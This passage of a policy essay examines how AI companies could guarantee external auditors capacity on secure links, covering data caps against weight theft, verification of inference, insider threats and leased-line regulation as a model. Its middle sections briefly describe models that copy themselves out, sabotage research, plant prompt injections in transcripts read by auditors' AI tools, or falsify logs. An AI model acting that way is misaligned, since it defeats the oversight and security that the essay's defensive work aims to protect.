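The level 3 limit would not apply to an auditor who only sends questions and receives text. But at 35 GB a day, the large test programme would reach the level 4 limit in three days and use up a month's allowance at level 5 in about 35 hours. These limits cover everyone's outbound data, not just the auditor's.

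The finished transcripts from the smaller, two-week audit specified earlier would fit within all three limits. They come to about 1.6 GB, assuming 2,000 runs of 200,000 tokens each. With RAND's tenfold safety margin, however, the level 3 limit would shrink to 2 GB a year and the level 4 limit to 10 GB a year.

Whether the cap matters also depends on who else uses the model. The LessWrong post *text compression can be used to help secure model weights* roughly estimates that a data centre run by a leading AI company sends out 1 to 10 TB of text a day. An audit that added 35 GB would increase this by 0.35% to 3.5%. If the model is unreleased and runs on an isolated cluster, the auditor's text might be one of the largest flows out of the building. Auditors may have most to learn from unreleased models, because nobody outside can test them.

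#### Getting more from a narrow line

Compression can help the company as well as the thief. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text generally compresses better than weights, so a company can tighten its cap without withholding any words. Simply sending token numbers instead of text would cut the daily 35 GB to about 19 GB. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token number needs 18 bits, while the roughly four characters of ordinary text it replaces need 32.

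The same paper suggests a stricter design in which the most capable model answers only very short questions from a weaker model, and the weaker model writes the full reply. This would work poorly for an auditor, because most of the words would come from the weaker model rather than the one being audited.

A company can also check that the outgoing text is genuine, since an attacker could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit such leaks. Models choose their words partly at random, but the software generates the randomness from a starting number called a seed. A separate server with the same model and seed can recompute the reply and, allowing for rounding, flag words the model would have been unlikely to choose.

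On a model with 30 billion parameters, this let an attacker use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity. In the researchers' example, the time to steal a 1 TB model rose from about one day to more than 200 days. If the same 200-fold slowdown applied to the audit link, stealing the model would take about 32 years instead of 58 days, or about three years for a copy one-tenth the size. This would make text-only links much safer, but the researchers have not shown it on a frontier model, and it depends on the checking server being secure.

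The check could also help the auditor, since a reply from a substituted model should fail it. But the company would normally run the checking server, so the auditor would need some reason to trust that server.

Activations are harder to protect. One layer's activations from the lie-detection experiment described earlier came to about 25 GB, half the level 5 monthly allowance. All 80 layers would come to about 2 TB, as much as the weights of a trillion-parameter model. An auditor who needs that much data would have to analyse it where the weights are stored.

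### What the safeguards cost the auditor

| Safeguard | How it protects the company | Cost to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Wide inbound and narrow outbound capacity | Large tests can enter, but stolen weights leave slowly | Less raw data to study outside |
| Computation beside the weights | Only results leave | The company controls the machines |
| Review of outputs | Reviewers can stop trade secrets and hidden data | Delay, and the company may see findings early |
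| Short-lived credentials | Stolen keys soon expire | Access depends on renewal |
| Separate machines | A retrained or damaged copy cannot reach customers | Less view of the live system |
| Logs that both sides hold | Neither side can quietly rewrite the record | Less privacy, and less room for other data |

Separate machines also give the company another copy of the weights to protect. RAND recommends that companies keep weights in a small number of centrally managed places.

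The conflict between security and auditing is sharpest in the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which builds on RAND's highest security level. A nonprofit task force wrote it with help from security staff at several AI companies. It is mainly for companies close to automating AI research, and the task force wants them to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

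Under the draft, the company's most sensitive network has no connection to outside networks. The weights are kept in enclosed areas within it, behind a hardware cap on outbound data. Only approved and signed programs can run there. Incoming data stays in isolation until both software and people have screened it for attacks.

An auditor would struggle with several of these measures:

- To save outbound capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning from its replies before they leave. Auditors who look for scheming especially want to read that reasoning.
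- A test of a model's safeguards may look exactly like the malicious data that the screening should stop. If company staff do the screening, they also see the test in advance.
- Before approving an auditor's program, the company would want to inspect it, which could reveal what the auditor is looking for.

As a compromise, the auditor could read the raw reasoning inside the secure area and take out only conclusions and a few examples. A reviewer both sides trust could screen the tests and outputs so that the company's developers don't see them first.

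The draft allows a company to join several secure sites, including remote offices, with encrypted connections similar to leased lines. Each connection passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw. An auditor could perhaps work in a secure room at the end of such a connection. The room would have to meet the company's security rules, so it would be more like a branch of the company than the auditor's own office.

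#### Keeping logs without leaking them

The full log of computing jobs and customer requests described earlier comes to 1 TB a day, which could make an outbound cap ineffective. A thief who hid weights in the log could steal a 2 TB model in two days. In the forum discussion *how would you steal model weights out of a datacenter*, one participant agrees that logs could be used to smuggle out weights and recommends making them much smaller in secure environments.

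The company could keep the full log and send the auditor a hash of the latest entries every minute. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 46 kilobytes a day. The auditor could then inspect selected entries on the company's premises and use the hashes to check that nobody had changed them. The auditor would also keep a separate record of every request sent over the link.

### Who might misuse the link?

#### A dishonest employee

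Some employees may already have access to a model's weights, so the main difficulty in stealing them would be getting a copy out unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to run tests without the company watching, but if the company promised not to look at the auditor's traffic, an employee could use the audit link to get the weights out.

RAND advises against any separate interface to a highly capable model that avoids the normal limits and monitoring. An auditor's endpoint with the filters switched off seems to break this rule. RAND's advice and the auditor's unfiltered access are easier to reconcile if the company monitors the link only for theft. It could measure the volume of traffic and use a seed check to confirm that the model wrote the replies, without letting staff read them. The hardware cap would apply no matter who sent the data.

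To prevent tampering, at least two people should approve any change to the link's software, as RAND recommends for other sensitive code. An employee who could change the software alone could make it leak the weights or alter what the auditor sees.

#### A dishonest or hacked auditor

Most auditors are much smaller than the companies they audit and may be easier to break into. RAND wants any supplier with access to sensitive material to match the company's own security. At level 3, it suggests a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger. Most nonprofit auditors probably couldn't afford this, so applying the standard strictly would leave the work to large firms and government bodies.

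A company could lower the security requirement by giving an auditor less that can be stolen. Someone who steals the login to a tightly capped text-only endpoint can misuse the model until the login expires, but cannot quickly copy it. The auditor's records might still attract spies, as wiretap records did in 2024. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation data and results.

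An auditor might also help a thief knowingly, or without understanding who the thief is. RAND notes that foreign agents can pretend to represent someone else and appeal to a person's beliefs, such as a wish for more transparency or slower AI progress. This could work on auditors as well as employees. A company can reasonably ask for background checks on auditors, but it could also use them to exclude critics, so an independent body could do the vetting instead.

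#### AI agents inside the company

The third possible insider is the AI itself. After the Hugging Face break-in and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure in 2026, a company can't assume that its agents will stay within the boundaries around an audit link.

Thiergart and colleagues treat models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves elsewhere as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect defences against foreign states to help, but their first draft has no measures specifically for misaligned models. An outbound cap is useful here because it applies without anyone having to identify whether a person or an agent is responsible.

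An agent could also attack the auditor by hiding instructions in the text it sends, a technique known as prompt injection. Auditors such as METR use AI agents to read transcripts, and these AI readers might follow the hidden instructions. Auditors can limit the damage by running the AI readers on machines that have no credentials for the link.

But a link could also protect evidence from tampering by agents. At level 4, RAND recommends sending monitoring logs through a one-way connection to a separate network, where attackers cannot edit them. Keeping a copy of the hashes on the auditor's computers would help for the same reason, though an agent that took over the company's systems could still falsify new entries.

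### Would embedded auditors avoid these risks?

Embedding an auditor in the company avoids the need for a permanent outside line and, as GovAI points out, has the further advantage that the company can supervise the auditor. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". METR's work inside Anthropic the following year showed that a company can arrange it.

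Embedding an auditor in the lab removes the risks of a remote connection, but the auditor is still an insider, who could be dishonest or have their company login stolen. RAND's level 4 rules give third parties no access to the weights or to the protected area around them, which could rule out some embedded work as well as some links.

Embedding auditors also makes one kind of leak more likely. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that companies use to improve their models. Unlike weights, some of this knowledge can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A limit on outbound data doesn't stop an auditor from remembering it, but an auditor at a remote endpoint would see much less of it.

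The added security reduces the auditor's independence. The company may be able to see every search and draft on a company laptop, and can use them to work out what the auditor suspects before the auditor has proved anything. The company also approves who comes in and can keep the evidence when the auditor leaves. If the two sides later disagree about what the auditor saw, the auditor may have only memory to rely on.

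A very narrow outbound link would reduce this last problem. Each evening, the auditor could send a hash of the day's notes and supporting evidence to colleagues outside the company. If a dispute arose later, an arbitrator could check the files kept at the company against the hash.

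## Who could be made to guarantee the link, and who would pay for it?

The main AI rules now in force do not require a company to guarantee an auditor any stated amount of capacity. Legislators could add such a requirement, and the rules for leased lines are a useful guide. Enough capacity to test a model's behaviour would be fairly cheap, but enough to re-run even a small part of its training would not be.

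A phone company has little reason to interfere with a line between two customers because it has no stake in what they send each other. On an audit link, the AI company being audited would also supply the line and house the machines. If the link failed at a moment that suited the company, the auditor would find it hard to tell whether the failure was accidental.

### Who else could act as the carrier?

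Cloud providers are the obvious candidates, since they already sell reserved capacity and many AI companies rent machines from them. A provider could promise the auditor a fixed number of accelerators, and its billing records would show how many it had set aside and when. But it could not promise that the AI company had loaded the right model onto them.

Cloud providers have conflicts of interest, however. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI, and all three develop their own models. AI companies are also among their largest customers. A provider that reported a shortfall could upset a customer worth billions of dollars to protect an auditor worth perhaps $480,000 a year, the price of the capacity in the worked specification.

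A firm that only rents out data-centre buildings has fewer conflicts of interest. It could guarantee a locked room and a fibre out of the building, but not a working model. Some AI companies own their data centres, so they have no landlord to provide this guarantee.

A public body could buy machines and require AI companies to load their models onto them, though this would create another copy of the weights to protect. It could also rent capacity from a cloud provider and share it among auditors, much as the CTBTO pays a contractor to connect its monitoring stations.

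In all these arrangements, the AI company still has to supply the model, the checkpoints and the records. It is probably most practical for someone else to provide and meter the machines, and for the AI company to be legally responsible for what runs on them.

### What leased-line law required

In 1992, many European phone companies still had a legal monopoly on some services, and businesses that wanted to compete with them in others needed their lines. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 92/44/EEC* (1992) set conditions for supplying these lines:

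- **A minimum set.** Phone companies had to offer five standard types of line, from an ordinary voice circuit to a digital line of about 2 Mbit/s.
- **Published terms.** They had to publish their prices, technical details, refund procedures, and typical delivery and repair times. Regulators reported each year on actual performance.
- **Prices based on cost.** The price could not depend on what the customer used the line for.
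- **Limits on disconnection.** If a phone company accused a customer of misusing a line, the regulator decided whether it could cut the customer off. Both sides could state their case, and the decision could not take effect until they had received it.

An audit law could similarly define a standard package for each form of link: the remote endpoint, the reserved machines and the workstation inside the company. Published terms would be a big change because, as Brundage and colleagues note, AI companies usually grant deeper access through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Charnock and colleagues expect that standard terms would also reduce the time both sides spend negotiating.

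The directive's limits on disconnection may be its most valuable part for an auditor, who might otherwise lose access after an unwelcome finding. The directive let phone companies interrupt service immediately in an emergency, as long as they told the customer and the regulator. The original examples of an emergency included strikes and war, but a later version listed only natural disasters and fire. Neither list includes hacking, the emergency an AI company would be most likely to claim. An audit law should allow a company to disconnect the link during a suspected hack, but require it to justify this to a regulator within a day or two.

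Any list of standard links would need regular updates. The directive let the European Commission revise the minimum set as technology changed. The EU later repealed the directive but kept a minimum set under a new law, according to the European Parliament's *Electronic communications* (2003). A fixed number of tokens per second would probably go out of date much faster than a 2 Mbit/s line did.

The duties would also have to cover more companies than the leased-line directive did. After a 1997 amendment, the Council of the European Communities' directive normally applied only to suppliers with significant market power, which regulators presumed a supplier had if its market share was 25%. Covering one supplier in each place was enough, because a customer could use that supplier. An auditor of one company's unreleased model cannot get access to it from another company, so every frontier company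 would need the duty.

### Equal terms with employees

Openreach, the part of BT that runs its local network, supplies both BT's own businesses and their rivals. Ofcom points out that a company in this position can gain by favouring its own businesses, for instance in how it handles requests for new kinds of access.

To prevent this, Openreach has to follow a rule called equivalence of inputs when it supplies leased lines. It must offer everyone, including the rest of BT, the same product on the same timescales and terms, through the same systems and processes, and with the same information.

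An equivalence rule goes further than the AI Evaluator Forum's demand that embedded auditors have the same access as senior employees, because it also covers timescales and processes. An AI company could give an auditor every tool its employees have and still put the auditor's jobs at the back of the queue. Under the rule, auditors and staff would book accelerators through the same system, and its records would show how long each had waited. If the safety team's jobs typically started after two hours and the auditor's after nine, the company would have to explain why.

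Equal treatment would not guarantee any particular capacity, and it works only for services that the company itself uses. An auditor may want something no employee has, such as a way to run tests the company cannot see.

Ofcom's rule also has exceptions, including BT's core network and Openreach's own use of dark fibre to build other services. Openreach must publish guidelines on how it handles requests for new kinds of access, respond within a reasonable time and give clear reasons for a refusal. VodafoneThree asked for clear timelines and a formal way to escalate delays, but Ofcom had not seen enough evidence that the process was working badly. An auditor with two weeks to test a model would need a fixed deadline for the response to its request.

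Strict equivalence can also be expensive. Several of Openreach's rivals want it to apply to underground ducts and telegraph poles, which they use to build their own networks. Openreach objects that this would raise its costs and take resources away from improvements its customers want more. Ofcom proposed to keep a looser rule for ducts and poles, under which Openreach must provide equal treatment where possible and justify any difference.

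The looser rule would probably suit AI companies better. A company has good reasons not to give an outsider every permission a senior employee has. But if it had to justify each difference, the auditor would know which permissions were missing and could challenge weak excuses.

### What AI rules require now

Current AI rules and proposals say more about whether outsiders should test a model than about how much capacity they should get.

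| Rule or proposal | Is it binding? | What it says about outside testing | Stated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No, but it is linked to a binding law | Testers should get appropriate access, information and time, and adequate resources | None |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The largest developers must report how far outside evaluators were involved | None |
| White House Accord | No | Companies should hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | None |
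| OpenAI's proposal for a US law | No | The government would test the most capable models, and outsiders would audit large developers every year | None |

The EU code gives companies a lot of discretion. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" access can mean best practice, the state of the art, or a more innovative process. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding, and the European Commission can fine a company that breaks it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that gave testers far too little capacity could therefore be fined, but the Commission would first have to decide how much was adequate.

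Khan notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 53 is already in force, with its own definitions and penalties. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report on each new frontier model. A developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing the model's catastrophic risks, but it can comply by reporting that none were.

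The White House Accord originally had no deadlines, but the six companies that signed it have since agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. By that date, each company should have external auditors, an internal team to monitor model safety, and a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

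The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Companies are also due to hire auditors a month before the standards have to be in place. Auditors who want a committed rate should ask for it before they sign, because they cannot count on the standards to provide one.

OpenAI's proposal, published in June 2026, would give the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CAISI would test the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not block a release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests.

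Khan warns that important terms in OpenAI's proposal, such as "severe risk", are undefined, and that agreeing on definitions could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents it covers. A committed rate would be easier to write into law, because the two sides can measure tokens per second without agreeing on what makes a model dangerous.

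The industry's own guidance also leaves companies to decide how much outside checking is worthwhile. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, describes companies as bringing in outsiders at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. It also warns, reasonably, that repeating all of a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power.

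### What if the company falls short?

If the link in the worked specification is down for four of its 14 days, the auditor can run each task only about seven times instead of ten. The chance of missing something the model does in one run out of ten then rises from 35% to 48%.

A service credit would do little to fix this. A credit for a quarter of the monthly charge would be about $10,000, and the auditor might not receive it until after the model was on sale. If the company supplied the capacity free, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for METR, there would be no charge to reduce.

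#### Larger payments

Telecoms contracts can be much tougher on late delivery. Ofcom's *Confirmation Decision under Section 96C of the Communications Act 2003* (2017) describes BT's contract for Ethernet leased lines, which gave BT 30 working days to install a line. BT owed the customer a month's rent for each day after that, up to 60 days, so a very late line could cost it five years' rent.

BT could extend the deadline with the customer's consent, and the contract let it assume consent in certain circumstances. Ofcom found that Openreach systematically misused this clause in 2013 and 2014. Openreach moved deadlines retroactively, even for orders it had already completed, to reduce the compensation it owed. Ofcom had evidence that senior managers did this deliberately and that Openreach's executive team knew.

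BT acknowledged the findings. Ofcom fined it £42 million after a 30% discount for settling the case. The International Business Times' *BT hit by record £42m fine over installation delays* reported that BT also expected to pay rivals about £300 million in compensation.

The large payments BT owed for late delivery gave it a reason to deliver on time, but also to change the record. An AI company could similarly classify an outage as maintenance or claim that the auditor had agreed to it. The auditor's own record of downtime would guard against this, and only written consent should count.

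The case also shows how slow penalties can be. Vodafone complained to Ofcom in August 2015, and the fine came in March 2017, more than two years after the misconduct ended. A fine like this may discourage other companies from cheating, but it comes too late to help an auditor with a deadline.

#### More time

An extension repairs the damage more directly, but it may need to be longer than the outage. In the worked specification, the auditor has 33 runs in progress at any time, and each takes about five and a half hours. If the link fails for one minute and the runs cannot resume, the auditor loses an average of nearly three hours of work on each. The contract should therefore make up the lost tokens as well as the lost minutes.

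Extra testing time is less useful after a release, because the public is already using the model. A regulator could solve this by requiring a minimum number of days of testing before release and counting only those on which the link delivered its committed rate. Each day the link fell short would then delay the release by a day.

OpenAI's proposal would do the opposite by letting a company release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the testing deadline because of limited bandwidth, hardware, staff or some other constraint. A company could then benefit from giving CAISI a slow link, unless the law made an exception for delays that the company caused. Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI misses a deadline, instead of automatic permission to release.

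Companies would reasonably worry that an auditor might exaggerate faults to hold up a release. Records from both ends of the link would help settle disputes, and the law could cap the total delay at, say, four weeks. Delaying a release does not stop a company from using the model internally, so the auditor should be able to report a serious shortfall to the regulator immediately.

#### Disclosure

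Where no regulator has the power to delay a release, the auditor can at least publish the shortfall. In the example above, the auditor could report that the company delivered 71% of the promised capacity, which made the audit more likely to miss rare behaviour. Publishing this costs almost nothing, and the contract should forbid the company from redacting it.

Disclosure depends on whether customers, investors or journalists care about the result, so it is a weaker remedy than a delay. But it requires no new law, and auditors could insist on it in the contracts that companies are due to sign this month.

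### Who should pay?

The simplest arrangement is for each AI company to pay for its own audits. The company under audit then hires and pays the auditor, which Khan calls the standard problem of auditor independence. Khan suggests rotating auditors and having someone independent choose them. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and urgent research into other ways to pay for audits.

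A lab that gives its auditor free capacity creates less of a conflict of interest than one that pays a fee, because the auditor cannot pay salaries with tokens. Some conflict remains, though. METR also uses the tokens it gets from companies for its own research and engineering, so losing them would hurt that work.

The greater danger is that the company decides how much capacity each auditor gets and could give more to friendly ones. If the law fixed the capacity and an outside body chose the auditor, the company could pay for the link without gaining much influence.

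#### A levy on AI companies

AI companies could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent board could divide the money among auditors. Financial auditing has a partial precedent. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of American listed companies, and a 2002 law funded it mainly through a compulsory fee on those companies, with larger ones paying more. The fee pays only for supervision, and listed companies still pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit supervisor for AI auditors, modelled on this board.

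A levy would give AI companies more influence than the fee gives listed companies, because there are few of them. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If they contributed equally and voluntarily, any one of them could cut the fund by a fifth by leaving. The levy would therefore have to be compulsory, with a fixed formula. Revenue would be the easiest basis to check, although computing power might better reflect how much auditing a company needs.

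#### Public money

Khan thinks government staff could do the testing themselves because there are so few developers. This might be quicker to set up than a new industry of certified auditors and easier to keep independent. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects expert staff to be a tighter constraint than computing power, because running a model takes far less computing than training one.

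A rough calculation supports this for tests of behaviour, but not for checks on training.

| Capacity reserved all year | Cost for one company | Cost for five companies | Share of a $100 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 tokens per second | $0.48 million | $2.4 million | 2.4% |
| 8 accelerators, for retraining or studying a model | $0.14 million | $0.7 million | 0.7% |
| 1,000 accelerators, for re-running 1% of training | $17.5 million | $88 million | 88% |

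The first row is based on the price of a mid-range model on Amazon's service, and the others on an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour. Frontier models would cost more, and none of the figures include staff or security costs.

Public funding would free auditors from depending on AI companies, but a government could cut their budget after an unwelcome report. It may also have a conflict of interest if it relies on the same companies' models for defence or other public services. It might be sensible to use public money for staff and tests of behaviour, and to require each company by law to supply the much larger capacity needed to check its training.

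### The cost of idle machines

Reserving capacity all year is wasteful if the auditor rarely uses it. An auditor that runs a 14-day audit every 110 days would need the full rate only 13% of the time. The yearly reservation would then cost about $10,400 for each day of use, compared with about $1,300 if the auditor could buy single days.

Several auditors could share links. Suppose eight auditors each need a full link 13% of the time, and their needs are independent. Three shared links would be enough about 99% of the time and would cost $1.4 million a year, compared with $3.9 million for eight separate links.

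However, auditors of the same company would all want capacity at the same time, just before a major release, when three links shared among eight auditors would give each less than half the full rate. Sharing between auditors of different companies would spread demand more evenly, unless the companies released their models in the same week. But the reserved machines would then have to run different companies' secret models in turn, and few companies would want their weights on machines that a rival had just used.

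A pool also needs a rule for busy periods. The 1992 directive treated fair distribution of scarce capacity as part of its ban on discrimination. An independent body could apply the same principle to auditors, for instance by guaranteeing each a minimum and giving the rest to whoever has the most urgent deadline.

Alternatively, the AI company could use the reserved machines until the auditor needs them, running research jobs that it can pause at short notice. The auditor would pay only for the time it used, plus a fee for priority. If the company recovered 80% of the value of the idle time, the yearly cost of that time would fall from about $420,000 to $84,000.

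The company might come to depend on the machines and be slow to return them. The contract could require it to hand them over within an hour, and the auditor could test this a few times a year by asking for the full committed rate without warning.
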